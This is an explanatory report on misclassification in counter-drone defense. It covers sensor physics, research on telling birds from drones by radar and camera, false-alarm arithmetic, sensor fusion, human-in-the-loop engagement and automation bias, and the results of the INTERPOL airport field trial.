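# Misclassification and Human Judgment in Automated Counter-Drone Defense

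## How a counter-drone system decides what it is looking at

A counter-drone system combines sensors, software and weapons to find drones and stop them. Armies use these systems to protect troops and bases, and civilian agencies use them around airports, stadiums and prisons. Officials call the field counter-UAS. UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, which includes the aircraft, its controller and the link between them. The part that acts on the drone, such as a missile, laser or radio jammer, is called the effector.

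The equipment and its crew may mistake a bird, a balloon, a friendly drone or an airliner for an enemy drone, or let an enemy drone through because it looks harmless. Both kinds of mistake have killed people. American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan after the defenders, by some accounts, presumed it was one of their own.

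Authorities divide the counter-drone process into different steps. *Military publishes handbook on how to identify, react to, and hide* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the guide published by the Pentagon's drone-defense task force in September 2026 has four: detect the drone, track it and identify it as hostile or friendly, defeat it, and report it. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units, lists detect, identify, decide and engage. Errors are easier to locate with a finer division into detection, tracking, classification (what kind of object it is), identification (whose it is and whether it is hostile), decision, engagement, and assessment of the result.

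### From a first reading to a track

When a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, flies toward an air base, it first enters the counter-drone system as a detection, a sensor reading strong enough to pass a threshold. A low threshold lets in clutter, the unwanted returns from trees, rain, traffic and buildings, while a high one may filter out the quadcopter too. According to *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a set of slides from a U.S. Department of Homeland Security test laboratory, some systems report any object in view, including birds and commercial planes, while others try to alert the operator only to likely drones.

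A single reading reveals little about an object, so the software links successive readings into a track, which it treats as one moving object with a speed, height and heading. This step can itself introduce errors. When several aircraft fly close together, a radar with coarse resolution cannot tell them apart, as Khawaja, Ezuma and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats*. The label the software then gives the track may be correct for only one of the objects in it.

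### What each sensor measures

Radar transmits radio waves and measures the echo. The delay gives the distance, and the change in frequency, called the Doppler shift, gives the speed toward or away from the antenna. The shift is

$$f_d = \frac{2v\cos\alpha}{\lambda}$$

where $v$ is the object's speed, $\alpha$ the angle between its direction of travel and the radar's line of sight, and $\lambda$ the wavelength. With a wavelength of three centimeters, a quadcopter flying straight at the radar at 15 meters per second shifts the echo by 1,000 hertz. If it hovers, or crosses at a right angle, the shift falls to zero, the same as for a parked truck. The spinning rotors still add small shifts of their own, the micro-Doppler signature, which software can use to separate drones from birds.

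Radar's main weakness is detecting small, slow objects near the ground. Khawaja and colleagues list a radar cross-section (the apparent size of an object to a radar) of 0.01 square meters for a common hobby quadcopter. Because echo strength falls with the fourth power of distance, a radar picks up such a drone at roughly a third of the range at which it would pick up a one-square-meter target. Traditional air-defense radars also filter out slow-moving echoes to keep clutter off the screen. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, Watling and Bronk (2024) describe watching air-defense systems track drones in Britain and the United States. They found that loosening the filter enough to show drones fills the display with false returns and greatly increases the crew's workload.

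A radio-frequency receiver picks up the signals that pass between a drone and its controller, without transmitting anything itself, and compares their frequency, bandwidth, modulation and timing with a library of known drones, as the Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* sets out. Several antennas together can locate the drone and often the pilot as well, which no other common sensor does. A receiver cannot detect a drone that sends no radio signal, for instance because it follows a programmed route or takes its commands through a fiber-optic cable. This is less of a problem with spy drones, since a drone that sends live pictures home has to transmit them somehow. DHS measured radio interference inside a stadium during a game and estimated that a rise of ten decibels would cut a receiver's range to about 30 percent of what it was. A receiver can also mistake other signals for a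 drone's. In a large American field exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk saw a counter-drone system classify the personal radios of friendly troops as drones and promptly knock out a whole squadron's communications.

Cameras detect drones by their contrast against the sky, in visible light or heat. They can show a drone's shape and sometimes what it carries, which makes them well suited to confirming a detection. But their range is short, and fog, rain or dust quickly degrades their images. Software must also filter out birds and misleading light effects.

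Microphones pick up the sound of motors, propellers and airflow. Watling and Bronk rate classification by sound as highly reliable, and report that people can learn to tell specific types of drone apart with little training. But microphones have a much shorter range than radar, background noise interferes with them, and one microphone gives only a direction, with no distance.

Most systems therefore combine sensors. In an example from DHS, a drone with an unfamiliar radio protocol and a tiny radar echo may still be noisy enough for microphones to direct a camera toward it. Combining sensors is particularly helpful for classification, because a single sensor can find a drone and still classify it poorly. DHS tested one short-range radar whose software weighs micro-Doppler, speed and echo size. It located the test drone at least once in 65 percent of flights but classified it correctly in only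 20 of 132 opportunities.

### Is it a drone, whose is it, and is it hostile?

Correctly labeling an object a "quadcopter" does not establish whether it is friendly or hostile. The term "identification" can add to the confusion, because DHS uses it to mean a drone's make and model or the address of its modem. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise identification without offering any way to tell friend from foe.

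If the quadcopter is a hobby drone, it doesn't belong to the base, but it is probably harmless. CISA, the U.S. agency for infrastructure security, advises in *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025) that most drone activity near critical infrastructure is likely non-threatening and lawful, though flight pattern and other indicators can justify a closer look. Knowing the drone's model helps little in judging whether it is a threat, since the Army's manual lists a commercial DJI Mavic among its examples of threat drones.

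A drone of the same shape may belong to a friendly unit. Crewed aircraft identify themselves with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio reply to a coded challenge. Larger drones can carry the equipment, but the codes must change often enough, probably daily, to make a captured transponder useless. Most quadcopters lack the payload capacity or battery power for it, and most of the sensors that detect them cannot send the challenge. The Army warns that many friendly drones have no IFF and are "similar or identical" to threat drones. Units therefore rely on flight plans, agreed corridors and warnings to the units below. Watling and Bronk doubt that any headquarters can keep precise track of friendly drones, because too many units launch too many of them. They report that Ukrainian and Russian air defenses have each caused a large proportion of their own side's losses of larger drones.

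An attack drone can be the easiest of the three to identify. The Shahed-136, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes, has a distinctive triangular wing and tends to fly straight between programmed turning points. Its type and behavior together are strong evidence that it is hostile, at least where no friendly forces fly anything like it. A quadcopter carrying a grenade offers no such evidence until a camera can make out the grenade. An attacker can also imitate friendly behavior. Watling and Bronk say this happened in Jordan, where the drone followed the path of American drones returning to base.

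So knowing a drone's type narrows down its owner and purpose only when that type has one kind of owner and one kind of use, which is less and less common. Sensors also cannot detect hostility directly. Commanders of American bases judge it from the totality of the circumstances, under guidance that the trade site C-UAS Hub covers in *JIATF 401 issues updated counter drone guidance for US military installations*. *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), an Inside Unmanned Systems article on a Pentagon handbook, recounts how unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia in December 2023. The Air Force had to move its F-22 fighters before officials could determine what was flying, who was flying it and why.

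### Counting right and wrong answers

For any yes-or-no question about a track there are four possible outcomes. For "is it a drone?" they are:

| | System raises an alarm | System raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is a drone** | Hit | Miss |
| **Object is something else** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The detection rate is the share of real drones that set off an alarm (hits divided by the sum of hits and misses). Precision is the share of alarms that are real (hits divided by the sum of hits and false alarms). The two can differ widely because precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common drones are among all the objects in view. Where birds vastly outnumber drones, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms.

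When the question changes to "is it hostile?", the same objects move to different cells. The hobby drone, a hit in the first table, becomes a false alarm in the second. A high score on the first question is therefore no evidence about the second, and buyers should ask which question a percentage refers to and what it leaves out. DHS's slides explain nine performance measures, including detection range, time to first detection and tracking accuracy, but none counts false alarms. Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024) wrote in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* that suppliers' performance claims were "currently not supported by evidence". Their method, developed largely at the Dutch research organization TNO, scores detection, tracking and identification separately as well as together.

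### Who decides, and on what

When the quadcopter is a kilometer from the base and still unidentified, the crew's response depends as much on a standing order as on the sensors. The U.S. Army uses three such orders. Under "weapons free", crews may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may engage only drones identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defense or on a superior's order. Choosing between "free" and "tight" therefore means deciding in advance whether the unit would rather risk shooting down a friendly drone or letting a hostile one through. Commanders also decide who holds engagement authority, the right to order or permit a shot. Delegating it to junior leaders speeds up the response but raises the risk of hitting friendly drones.

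Software can take over part of this, and three terms describe the role left to people. With a human *in* the loop, the system may find the target, label it and aim, but a person must approve each engagement before the system fires.

With a human *on* the loop, the system can engage without a person's approval, but an operator watches and can stop it. The protection this gives depends on how much time the operator has to intervene and what the screen shows.

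With a human *out of* the loop, nobody takes part after the system is switched on. People exercise judgment only beforehand, when they choose the place, time and permitted targets.

All three terms concern the shot itself, so an operator who approves an engagement because an icon has turned red is in the loop, even though the software produced the answers to all three questions about the drone. The Pentagon handbook instead assigns sorting, correlation and flagging to artificial intelligence and leaves people to choose what to engage, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. That division works only if the people do more than repeat what the software flagged.

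Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. An operator may fire on a track because the display labels it hostile, or overlook a real drone because no alarm sounded. Even careful operators can make these mistakes, because after seeing the label be right a hundred times they have good reason to trust it and very little practice at catching its errors.

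### What the response puts at risk

Effectors fall into three groups. Kinetic effectors (guns, missiles, nets and interceptor drones) strike or catch the drone. Directed-energy weapons damage it with a laser or a burst of microwaves. Electronic effectors jam its control link or satellite navigation, feed it a false position, or take over its controls.

A kinetic hit on the quadcopter brings down debris and possibly a live payload, and any bullets or missiles that missed also fall. The Army's remedy is to engage early, over enemy forces or empty ground, but this conflicts with careful identification, which usually improves as the drone comes closer. A laser leaves no stray bullets, but its energy can travel far past the target and bend unpredictably in some weather, so Watling and Bronk think clearing a safe field of fire may be harder than for a gun. Microwave weapons cover a cone, so they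 can hit several drones at once but also endanger any friendly electronics inside it.

A drone that loses its control link to jamming may land or fly back to its operator, according to GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress. For a misidentified hobby drone, that is a far better outcome than being hit by a missile, but a jammed drone can also crash. Many drones share radio bands with Wi-Fi, and DHS cautions that jamming those bands can disrupt public communications and even other counter-drone equipment. Jamming satellite navigation can also deprive passing aircraft of the same signals. Watling and Bronk observed an operation in March 2024 in which electronic protection against drones disabled the system that shows friendly positions across an entire division's front, and troops went back to paper maps for a prolonged period.

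When a crew fires a missile at the wrong object, most of the harm comes from the misidentification and is irreversible. A jammer can harm bystanders even when the crew has identified the drone correctly, because it interferes with a band of frequencies over an area.

The last step is to find out what happened. Examining the wreckage of a downed drone may reveal a wrong identification. If the drone loses its link and flies home instead, there is no wreckage, and the crew may never learn whether it belonged to a spy or a hobbyist. It may also have already done its job, since a reconnaissance flight may need only a few minutes of recorded video. The Army asks brigade staff to assess the defense after each engagement and pass the lessons up and down the chain of command.

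## Experiments on telling birds from drones by radar and camera

Most of the objects that a drone-detection radar tracks are not drones. In *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2023) counted the tracks that the Thales Gamekeeper radar formed during 24-hour recordings at six sites in Britain and France. Within a range of 7.5 kilometers and a 90-degree field of view, site averages ranged from about 6,500 tracks an hour at a national airport to 11,200 in an area of towns, villages and farmland. Nearly all of these were cars, pedestrians, birds and other non-drone objects. Birds are the hardest to distinguish from small drones because they are similar in size, speed and height.

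### Why the size of the echo is not enough

A radar can't sort small drones from birds by echo strength, because small drones don't reflect much more than birds do. Ahmad and colleagues put the radar cross-section of the smallest drones far below 0.01 square meters, and *μDopplerTag* (Yerushalimov, Vovchuk and colleagues, 2026) gives about 0.001 square meters for the DJI Mini 2, a popular 249-gram quadcopter. A radar sensitive enough to detect such a drone also detects birds in large numbers.

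Atkinson, Jahangir and colleagues (2023), in *The role of target signatures in bird-drone classification*, used a rooftop radar at the University of Birmingham, about four kilometers from the city center, to compare the signal-to-noise ratios of many birds and drones. This ratio measures how far an echo stands out from the background. The weakest echoes came from birds and the strongest from drones, but the two overlapped across a wide middle range.

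### What spinning rotors add to the echo

Micro-Doppler gives a better clue. The shift from each moving part follows the same Doppler formula as the shift from the body. Narayanan, Tsang and Bharadwaj (2023), in *Classification and Discrimination of Birds and Small Drones*, work this out for a rotor blade 10 centimeters long that turns 56 times a second. The tip moves at

$$v = 2\pi \times 0.10 \times 56 \approx 35.2 \text{ m/s}$$

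and with their 10 GHz radar, which has a wavelength of three centimeters, the largest shift is

$$f_d = \frac{2v}{\lambda} = \frac{2 \times 35.2}{0.03} \approx 2{,}350 \text{ Hz}$$

In the same experiments the echo from a broad-winged hawk reached only about 5 meters per second, which corresponds to some 330 hertz.

Birds and drones differ in the pattern of these frequency shifts as well as their size. One blade of a drone's rotor approaches the radar while the opposite blade moves away, so the shifts spread evenly to both sides of the frequency reflected by the drone's body. A bird's wings move up and down together, which makes the pattern lopsided, and many birds stop flapping to glide. Engineers plot the shifts against time in an image called a spectrogram, and most recent classifiers are neural networks trained to recognize these images.

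Micro-Doppler is limited because rotor blades reflect very little. Ahmad and colleagues put the rotor echo 15 to 20 decibels below the body's, or between a thirtieth and a hundredth of its power. Since echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, a radar that can just detect a drone's body at five kilometers could detect its rotors only out to about two. Carbon or plastic blades and blade guards shorten that distance further. In a city, spinning parts in roof fans, generators and air-conditioning units can produce false rotor signatures.

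### What the radar experiments found

Narayanan and colleagues distinguished drones from birds with 96 percent accuracy, using a radar on a cart three to fifteen meters from the drone. Their test set held 152 drone images and 86 bird images. Accuracy fell to 85 percent when the classifier chose among five classes: three drone models, large birds and small birds. Rahman (2020) also notes that separating two types of drone by micro-Doppler is harder than separating a drone from a bird.

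The conditions were far easier than those at an air base. The blades reflected so weakly, even at this distance, that the team stuck reflective tape to the tips. The birds were two eagles, a hawk and a kestrel at a sanctuary, flying between perches inside an enclosure. The researchers also kept only the spectrograms that showed micro-Doppler, which excluded the hardest cases. The experiment still shows that rotors and wings look different on radar when the returns are clear.

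The Birmingham experiments took place at more realistic distances and in a city. Atkinson and colleagues used an L-band staring radar (wavelengths of 15 to 30 centimeters), which watches its whole sector continuously instead of sweeping a beam around as an ordinary radar does. They flew three DJI quadcopters, from the tiny Mini 2 to the large Matrice 300. To track the birds' positions, they fitted satellite trackers to homing pigeons released 2.5 kilometers from the radar and, at a rural site, to trained birds of prey. A neural network classified images that each covered five seconds of flight. On 3,632 test images, it correctly classified 90.1 percent of birds and 90.0 percent of drones.

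Two features of the test make these figures less certain. Only 137 of the 1,818 bird images came from birds with trackers; the rest came from passing objects that nobody had confirmed were birds. The team also kept each flight entirely in either the training set or the test set, but both sets contained the same three drone models, so the result provides little evidence of how the network would perform on a drone model it was not trained on.

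### Drones whose rotors do not show

The Mini 2 left no visible rotor lines in the Birmingham spectrograms because its six-centimeter blades returned too little energy. White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) devoted *Bird and micro-drone spectral width and classification* to what can still distinguish a small drone from a bird when the rotor lines are missing. They used the same kind of radar and flew the Mini 2 and the 895-gram Mavic 3.

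A drone's body is rigid, so its radar echo occupies a narrow band of frequencies that stays fairly constant, while the echo from a single bird's body is usually wider and fluctuates more. A simple classifier using only the width of this band was about 83 percent accurate when each target was alone. When other birds flew nearby, the radar could not separate their echoes from the target's, and accuracy fell by up to 18 percentage points. A neural network was about 89 percent accurate on the crowded data, but it still misclassified nearly 14 percent of the bird images as drones.

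That 89 percent may be too high. Nearly all the drone flights took place within two kilometers of the radar, while the birds were spread over its whole field of view, so a network could partly learn to tell near objects from far ones instead of drones from birds. The team also chose its bird tracks by eye and kept only the unambiguous ones. White later assembled a larger collection from the same city for *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance* (2024), with 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks at ranges up to five kilometers. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent for drones with visible rotor signatures and was about 90 percent for those without. The gap matters because small drones are the cheapest, the easiest to obtain, and easy to conceal.

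Another approach classifies targets by their flight path instead of their rotors. Tsakirakis (2022), in *Classification of Birds and Drones Exploiting Kinematic Properties for Surveillance Radars*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology and the radar maker Thales, used features such as average speed, changes of heading and curvature. Accuracy was above 98 percent for every observation time tried, from 4 to 30 seconds. But the drone tracks were simulated, while the bird tracks were satellite tracker recordings of real birds, so the classifier may have learned to tell simulated tracks from real ones. Tsakirakis then used tracks from a real portable radar, most of which had no labels. An algorithm sorted them into 749 birds and 2,609 drones, and there was no way to determine how many were misclassified.

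*Tracking and Classification of Drones and Birds at a Far Distance*, a conference paper in NATO's science and technology series, applies a similar idea to targets more than 500 meters away. Its method runs several models of motion side by side, such as straight flight, acceleration and steady turns, to track and classify the target. It relies on the observation that birds usually maneuver more than small drones do at low altitude. Ahmad and colleagues caution that birds and drones overlap heavily in speed, height and turns, and that classification by path features alone can perform fairly poorly. They also note that racing drones and other drones flown by hand can move erratically. Classification by flight path is therefore likely to work best on drones that follow programmed routes and worst on those that a pilot steers at a target.

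*Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (Rai, Alex and Chattopadhyay, 2026) estimates the rotation rate and blade length of several drones at once from fewer radar pulses than usual, though only in simulation. Yerushalimov and colleagues (2026) solve the problem of weak radar echoes from rotor blades by changing the blades, which is possible only for friendly drones.

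In one experiment, researchers attached small metal-foil stickers to a drone's rotors, shaped to resonate at the radar's frequency of 3.35 GHz. One sticker raises the blinking part of the echo to about the same strength as the echo from the whole drone. A quadcopter has eight blades, and each can carry a sticker or not, so the pattern forms a code that the radar can read from the spectrogram. Indoors, a neural network told 43 codes apart with 99 percent accuracy when the signal was more than 9 decibels above the noise, but accuracy was only about 10 percent when signal and noise were equal. Some codes are hard to separate because the radar signal does not show which rotor carries which sticker.

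The team chose seven codes that were easy to tell apart and tested them outdoors on a drone flying within 20 meters of the antenna. Recognition was reliable down to 7 decibels. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping two-second windows and divided the windows at random between training and testing, so some test windows may share a second of signal with training windows, which would inflate the score. They extrapolated from echo strength to estimate that the tags could work at several kilometers.

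If the tags do work at such distances, they would help identify friendly quadcopters too small for IFF equipment. A sticker needs no power and weighs almost nothing. But unlike an IFF code, it must be physically replaced to be changed, and an enemy who recovers one drone can copy the pattern. A missing tag is also weak evidence of hostility, since hobby drones and birds would have none either.

### Cameras and the Drone-vs-Bird Challenge

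Distant drones are difficult for cameras because they occupy so little of the picture. A camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 30-degree field of view covers about 536 meters at a distance of one kilometer, so a drone 35 centimeters wide spans two or three pixels. Many detection networks first shrink the picture to 640 pixels wide, which makes the drone less than one pixel wide. Chen, Sa and colleagues (2026), in *SDD-YOLO*, list the tiny number of pixels, cluttered backgrounds and the need to process video in real time as the main obstacles for cameras that look up from the ground.

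Researchers compare methods in the Drone-vs-Bird Detection Challenge, a contest that began in 2017 and reached its eighth edition in 2025. Entrants must find the drones in videos that may also contain birds. In their call on the site of the 2025 conference, IJCNN, the organizers list weak contrast, long range, reduced visibility and structured backgrounds as the conditions to overcome. In the 2020 contest, entrants had the most trouble with very distant drones and footage from a moving camera.

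The score is mean average precision, or mAP. The network draws a box around each suspected drone and attaches a confidence value. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more drones but also admits more false boxes, and average precision summarizes that trade-off across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

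*Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (Laroca, dos Santos and Menotti, 2025) describes a system that finished among the top three in the 2025 contest. The system examines each frame whole and in enlarged segments, so that small drones keep more of their pixels. It also checks neighboring frames to recover drones it missed. The contest supplied 77 videos. Laroca and colleagues trained on 70 and tested the design on the other 7, which they chose for variety. With so few test videos, one difficult video can shift the average score a lot. Scores also depend on which videos are in the set, so a higher score in a later contest does not necessarily mean a better detector.

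An air-defense crew cannot tell how often alarms will be false from mean average precision (mAP), even when it is good. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which studies training on synthetic weather and seasons, therefore reports the share of missed drones and the share of false detections separately, for three public datasets and two recordings of its own. It also groups results by the drone's size in the shrunken image, because performance depends strongly on that size.

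Classifying close-up pictures of birds or drones is easier, and the remaining errors tend to be false alarms. *Drone recognition using deep learning methods*, a 2026 comparison of several image classifiers, reported high accuracy for all of them, and their main mistake was labeling birds as drones. Every picture showed a bird or a drone, so the test included no balloons or distant airliners. In *Drone Detection and Tracking in Real-Time by Fusion of Different Sensing Modalities* (2022), a video detector sorted objects into airplanes, birds, drones and helicopters. Its average precision for the four classes ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across three distance bands, and fell as low as 0.65 for birds.

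A classifier can also look excellent because an earlier step has removed the difficult cases. The camera system in *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) watches for birds of prey near wind turbines. Its classifier mistook only 1.1 percent of other objects for birds and missed 0.7 percent of birds, although it sometimes mistook paragliders for birds. But the detection step before it had a recall of about 62 percent, so many objects never reached the classifier.

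### What tests on strong signals leave out

Ahmad and colleagues criticize the published radar scores more broadly. Most scores come from simulated data or from drones that return a strong signal, and researchers report them using measures borrowed from general image recognition. A drone at the edge of a radar's range returns a weak signal in which the rotor lines disappear first, and the accuracy of neural networks drops sharply. Averages over a whole dataset also hide poor performance at particular times and sites.

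They propose measures closer to what an operator experiences: false alarms per hour, the delay before the system first labels a drone correctly, and the share of drones it ever labels correctly. They demonstrated these measures by running an experimental classifier on about four hours of Gamekeeper recordings from 25 live trials. The recordings contained more than 55,000 tracks, and over half of the drone flights were more than three kilometers away.

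| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% |
| Share of the time that a tracked drone had the correct label | 83% |
| Share of drones labeled correctly at least once | 98% |
| Average delay before the first correct label | 9 seconds |
| False alarms | 3.4 an hour |

The accuracy figure is as good as most in the literature, but it does not show that the system raised 3.4 false alarms an hour. Customers often ask for no more than one false alarm a day, or even one in several days or weeks. Ahmad and colleagues consider that unrealistic for radar alone if it must also detect very small drones over towns and countryside. Several of them worked for Thales, which sells the radar, so this admission runs against their employer's interest. They add that the figures come from experimental software and should not be taken to represent the commercial product.

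The Birmingham experiments, which involved some of the same researchers who made this criticism, answer part of it. They used real drones and real clutter, and White collected data out to five kilometers. But the Birmingham teams used test sets with equal numbers of birds and drones, which cannot show how many alarms would be false on an ordinary day.

### Forty false alarms for one drone

Suppose that a radar at a quiet site tracks 1,000 birds and one drone in a day, and that its classifier is right 96 percent of the time on each. It will flag the drone with a probability of 0.96 and wrongly flag 4 percent of the birds, which is 40 of them. Precision is then

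$$\frac{1 \times 0.96}{1 \times 0.96 + 1{,}000 \times 0.04} = \frac{0.96}{40.96} \approx 2.3\%$$

So about one alarm in 43 is real. In the laboratory, Narayanan and colleagues measured a precision of 98 percent for drones with almost the same error rates. The whole difference comes from the proportion of drones among the objects observed, which was nearly two-thirds in their test images.

Even if the classifier detected every drone, precision would rise only to 2.4 percent. Reducing the rate at which it mistakes birds for drones helps much more. Cutting that rate from 4 percent to 0.4 percent raises precision to about 19 percent, and getting down to one false alarm for each drone detected requires a rate of roughly 0.1 percent.

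Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Narayanan and colleagues' published figures imply that three of the 86 bird images were labeled as drones. Even if all 86 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 10 percent, or 10 to 100 false alarms a day in the example. The images came from four birds, so the uncertainty is wider than that.

The example also understates the number of birds and other objects. Ahmad and colleagues' classifier raised a false alarm on about 3 tracks in 10,000, less than a hundredth of the 4 percent rate assumed above. But it had to classify thousands of tracks an hour, so at the measured rate it would still produce around 80 false alarms a day. With one drone a day, precision would be near 1 percent.

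An alarm every 18 minutes may be acceptable if it only turns a camera, but not if it triggers firing. A later section discusses how low the rate must be before a system fires on its own.

### Watching longer and adding a second sensor

One way to reduce misclassification is to observe the target for longer. In Ahmad and colleagues' trials, the classifier's label was right only 83 percent of the time, but 98 percent of the drones were labeled correctly at some point. White and colleagues found that averaging the width of the body echo over 12 seconds separated isolated birds from drones better than a single reading did. In the wind-turbine system, a bird's changing posture over three or four seconds was enough to predict its species with more than 99 percent accuracy.

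A drone flying at 15 meters per second covers about 135 meters during an average delay of nine seconds. Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a drone heading for an airport's landing path at that speed. Controllers have two minutes to warn pilots if the drone is classified 1.8 kilometers away, and four minutes if it is classified at 3.6 kilometers.

The other remedy is a second sensor. If a radar and a camera each mistake 4 percent of birds for drones, and the system raises an alarm only when both agree, then independent errors would coincide for just 0.16 percent of birds. But errors are seldom independent. If $p$ is the error rate of each sensor and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong about the same bird is

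$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The first term is what independence would give, and the second is the penalty for sharing weaknesses. Applied to the day with 1,000 birds and one drone, it gives these results:

| Correlation between the errors | False alarms a day | Chance of flagging the drone | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.6 | 92% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 93% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 11 | 93% | 8% |
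| 0.5 | 21 | 94% | 4% |
| 1 (same errors) | 40 | 96% | 2% |

Even a modest correlation of 0.1 removes more than half of the gain in precision. The table also shows that requiring agreement makes the system miss more drones, because it misses a drone whenever either sensor does. Raising the alarm when either sensor reports a drone would catch more drones but nearly double the false alarms if the errors were independent.

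The same conditions can cause radar and cameras to fail together. Distance weakens the radar echo and shrinks the camera image. A gliding bird holds its wings still, which removes the wingbeat from the spectrogram and makes the silhouette more like that of a fixed-wing drone. Errors are even more strongly correlated across repeated looks by one sensor, since a gull that resembles a drone in one five-second image will often resemble one in the next. Averaging over repeated looks therefore removes random errors in the label but does not correct the error when a bird consistently resembles a drone.

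Sensors that rely on different physical effects should share fewer errors. A bird transmits no radio signals, so a bird that radar misclassifies as a drone is unlikely to trigger a false alarm in a radio receiver as well. But a system that requires a radio signal will miss every drone that does not transmit one. Ahmad and colleagues expect that several sensors together can meet the strict limits on false alarms that radar alone cannot, although they do not test such a combination.

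These experiments also suggest using what operators know about the site. Software could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm near a busy road or while large flocks are migrating. This would remove many false alarms with little downside on an ordinary day, but an attacker who learned the rule could fly a drone along the road to make an alarm less likely.

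## Field trials of complete detection systems

A complete system has to work outdoors amid everything that moves or transmits at its site. Trials of whole systems are expensive, and organizers have published few results. The most detailed results come from an exercise that INTERPOL held with the Norwegian police at Oslo's Gardermoen airport in September 2021. INTERPOL published the scores in its *Drone Countermeasure Exercise Report* (2022).

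### Seventeen systems at a working airport

Seventeen systems took part over three days, while about 2,000 airliners and other aircraft took off and landed. Police pilots flew set routes inside a zone two kilometers square, below 400 feet. The organizers chose six common, unmodified drone models weighing from 249 grams to 3.8 kilograms. They reasoned that most airport intrusions come from careless or ignorant hobbyists, and conceded that a skilled attacker would most likely get past any commercial system.

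For each test, the organizers recorded the operator's screen and collected the system's log, the drone's flight log and an observer's notes. They then aligned these records by time to compare what the drone did with what the system displayed. Checking the results took about four months. The organizers ran 61 tests on 52 flights because they could test receivers and cameras on the same flight, but had to test radars one at a time to keep them from interfering with one another.

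A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone and another 50 for placing it within 100 meters. It earned smaller amounts for details such as the drone's speed, height and model and the pilot's position. It lost points for detecting the drone late or losing track of it, and three points for each false alarm. INTERPOL remarks that a false alarm at an airport can arguably be as serious as a real drone. Yet its own scale deducted only 48 points for sixteen false alarms, less than the 50 it awarded for detecting one drone.

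INTERPOL published points instead of error rates, but dividing the false-alarm penalties by three gives the number of false alarms. In the table below, a run is one system monitoring one flight. The table omits three result sheets whose scores do not add up, evidently because INTERPOL printed figures from other tests on them.

| Sensors in use | Runs | Runs with the drone detected | Minutes observed | False alarms | False alarms per hour |
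|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivers, cameras and microphones | 20 | 19 | 159 | 19 | 7 |
| Radar alone | 8 | 8 | 58 | 25 | 26 |
| Several sensors combined | 15 | 14 | 113 | 11 | 6 |

The systems detected the drone in 41 of 43 runs, but their false alarms varied far more. The radars raised one about every two minutes, though this figure is based on three radars and less than an hour of observation. Five of the seven systems without radar raised none, while one raised 11 in a flight of under nine minutes. INTERPOL's tables do not list what set off the alarms, so birds, vehicles and airliners are all possible causes.

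Combined systems did much better than radar alone. Even the three that included a radar raised only about six false alarms an hour. This fits the earlier calculation for adding a second sensor. However, different manufacturers supplied the two groups, so some of the difference may come from better products.

Detection was sometimes slow. The radars took an average of 62 seconds from the start of the flight to detect the drone, though the drone may have spent part of that time climbing. One combined system took four and a half minutes, more than half of the flight.

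INTERPOL's comparison of the three sensor types is unreliable. It gives radar the lowest average score, 223 points, against 253 for the receivers, cameras and microphones and 249 for combined systems. But it divides the radars' total by 15 runs when only 11 have a score. Dividing by 11 gives 304, the highest of the three. Radar, which raised the most false alarms, therefore also earned the most points, as one would expect when each false alarm deducts so few points. The best combined system has a published average of 399 only because INTERPOL left out the run in which it detected nothing. Counting that run lowers the average to 266.

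The conditions favored the systems in several ways. It rained during the radar and combined tests, so the pilots flew only the 3.8-kilogram DJI Matrice 210, the largest drone they had. The receivers' signal libraries included popular models, and INTERPOL cautions that custom-built or modified drones might have produced different results. The suppliers' own trained staff operated the equipment, whereas in routine airport use the operator would probably be an employee or a police officer. However, suppliers had nine hours to install and adjust their systems, and some needed longer, which INTERPOL blames mainly on the suppliers' "unjustified optimism".

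The jamming tests suggest the same optimism. Each supplier chose a starting distance between 1,000 and 1,500 meters, and the pilot flew the drone 100 meters closer after each failed attempt. None of the nine jammers worked at its starting distance. Seven worked at between 300 and 1,000 meters, one never worked, and INTERPOL disqualified the ninth for jamming satellite navigation, which the rules banned because it could endanger aircraft.

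### The European test method

INTERPOL then joined COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project to develop a common test so that results from different trials could be compared. De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*. CEN, the European standards body, published the full method in *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a workshop agreement, which is a preliminary document without the status of an official standard.

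The project reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe and consulted police forces before choosing ten scenarios: a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border. Each scenario specifies the area to protect, the drones to expect and their likely behavior. Users can add their own scenarios.

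Every test drone carries a GPS logger. Manufacturers submit their systems' output in a common format, and analysts match it to the drone's true path. They score detection, tracking and identification separately so they can see where a system fails.

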